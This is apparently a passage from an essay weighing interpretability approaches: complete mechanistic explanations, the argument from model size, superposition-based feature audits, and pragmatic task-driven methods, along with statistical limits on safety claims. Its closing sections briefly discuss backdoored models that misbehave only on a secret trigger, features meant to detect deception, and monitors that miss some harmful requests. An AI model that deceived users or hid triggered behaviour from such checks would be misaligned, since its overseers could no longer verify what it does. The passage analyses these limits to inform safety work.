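Two of the same researchers also defend the field. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) propose that researchers first work out what a system computes and by what steps, then look for the parts that carry out those steps, because a theory of the steps narrows the search. They note that neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in speech, but understood the role of each structure better only after proposing a sequence of computations.

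Vilas and colleagues ask for complete explanations, and they object to studies that find a neuron with an effect on some behaviour but don't specify the neuron's operation. A complete explanation in their sense describes every step of one ability. It need not predict each component's activity on every possible input, which an exhaustive characterisation would have to do.

### The argument from size

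AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion without using complexity theory. It argues that if an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind could capture an advanced model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. Such an explanation fits in about a kilobyte, while the model's weights fill terabytes, a billion times more. Shortening the explanation means leaving out rare cases that follow no simple rule, and rare cases are often the dangerous ones.

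A short description doesn't always imply a smaller model. A page of rules defines perfect play in chess, but nobody can turn that page into a fast program that plays perfectly. The inference is more convincing for descriptions that also give quick answers, which are the ones people can use. It applies to the model as a whole, so a single component may still have a short description even if the model doesn't.

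The essay recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual parts. This approach may well be more productive, but it doesn't remove the problem of rare cases. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that directions across a whole layer changed their apparent meaning between data sets, as individual neurons did.

### The case for ambitious understanding

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of bottom-up interpretability. Vilas and colleagues describe researchers in this programme as dividing a network into the smallest possible parts, studying them without a prior theory, and combining the results until they can explain the model's behaviour.

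*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) explains that a complete list of a model's features would be valuable because it would let researchers make claims about all of them, for instance that none takes part in deliberately deceiving users. A model has vastly fewer features than possible inputs, so researchers could in principle check every feature.

This plan requires a claim about all parts instead of all inputs, but the labels still have to be right. If sampled text is the only evidence that a feature detects Arabic, the feature may also respond to something nobody tested. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders leave part of each layer's values unexplained. The model may use that part too.

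Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to find the largest of four numbers. Understanding a model's mechanism made proofs about its behaviour on every input much shorter. This result is better evidence for the ambitious view, but nobody has done anything comparable for a large language model.

### The case for partial, task-driven work

In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more pragmatic approach. They recommend choosing a problem that matters for safety, measuring progress on a concrete test task, and trying simple methods first, whether or not these reveal how the whole model works.

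The simple method is worth trying, for example when steering which language a model answers in. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that adding the average difference between a model's internal values for different languages scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while a version that used sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two versions changed different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the only reason for the gap.

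A good description of when neurons are active may also be a poor guide to which ones to change. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced some neurons' values with those from a prompt about the year 2000. If the changed neurons carry the year, the model should output 2001. On most tasks of this kind, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions did about as well as random ones. Neurons chosen by measuring their response to the relevant words did far better.

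However, success on a task doesn't prove that the explanation behind it is correct. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which an edit changes a model's answer by sending a signal along a normally dormant path, so the edit's success doesn't show how the model ordinarily produces its answers. This may not matter to someone who only wants to control the answer, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to predict what the unedited model will do.

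### Must a safety claim cover every input?

The need for complete coverage depends largely on who chooses the inputs. If the inputs come from ordinary use, a low failure rate can be enough, provided the samples resemble that use. Three million samples without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. A service with 100 million requests a day might still see up to 100 failures daily. That is tolerable if the failures are answers in the wrong language, but not if they are instructions that help somebody build a weapon.

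If an attacker chooses the inputs, the average rate offers little protection, because the attacker looks for the exceptions. The same is true if somebody has trained a model to misbehave only when a secret trigger appears. In these cases, the pessimists and the advocates of ambitious understanding object to sampling for the same reason, but they draw opposite conclusions.

Supporters of task-driven work can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be perfect to be worth having. A monitor that misses 5% of harmful requests is still useful if other safeguards stop some of the ones it misses. But it can't support the claim that no harmful request gets through.

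### May a summary have exceptions?

A summary with exceptions can still be exact if it lists them. For example, "words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'" is short and easy to check. However, it is hard to know that the list is complete. A component with thousands of unrelated exceptions also has no readable summary of this kind.

The alternative is to bound how common the exceptions are. Sampling can do this for text from a stated source, and a proof can sometimes do it for the entire domain. The proof of 95.3% accuracy by Gross and colleagues covers every input, but the model could still be wrong on up to about 790,000 of them, and the proof doesn't identify which ones.

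Whether an incomplete characterisation is acceptable depends on the worst that could happen on an input it does not cover. For a model that finds the largest of four numbers, an upper limit on the number of mistakes is informative enough. For a component meant to detect attempts at deception, even a single missed case might matter, and only a proof without exceptions would rule one out.
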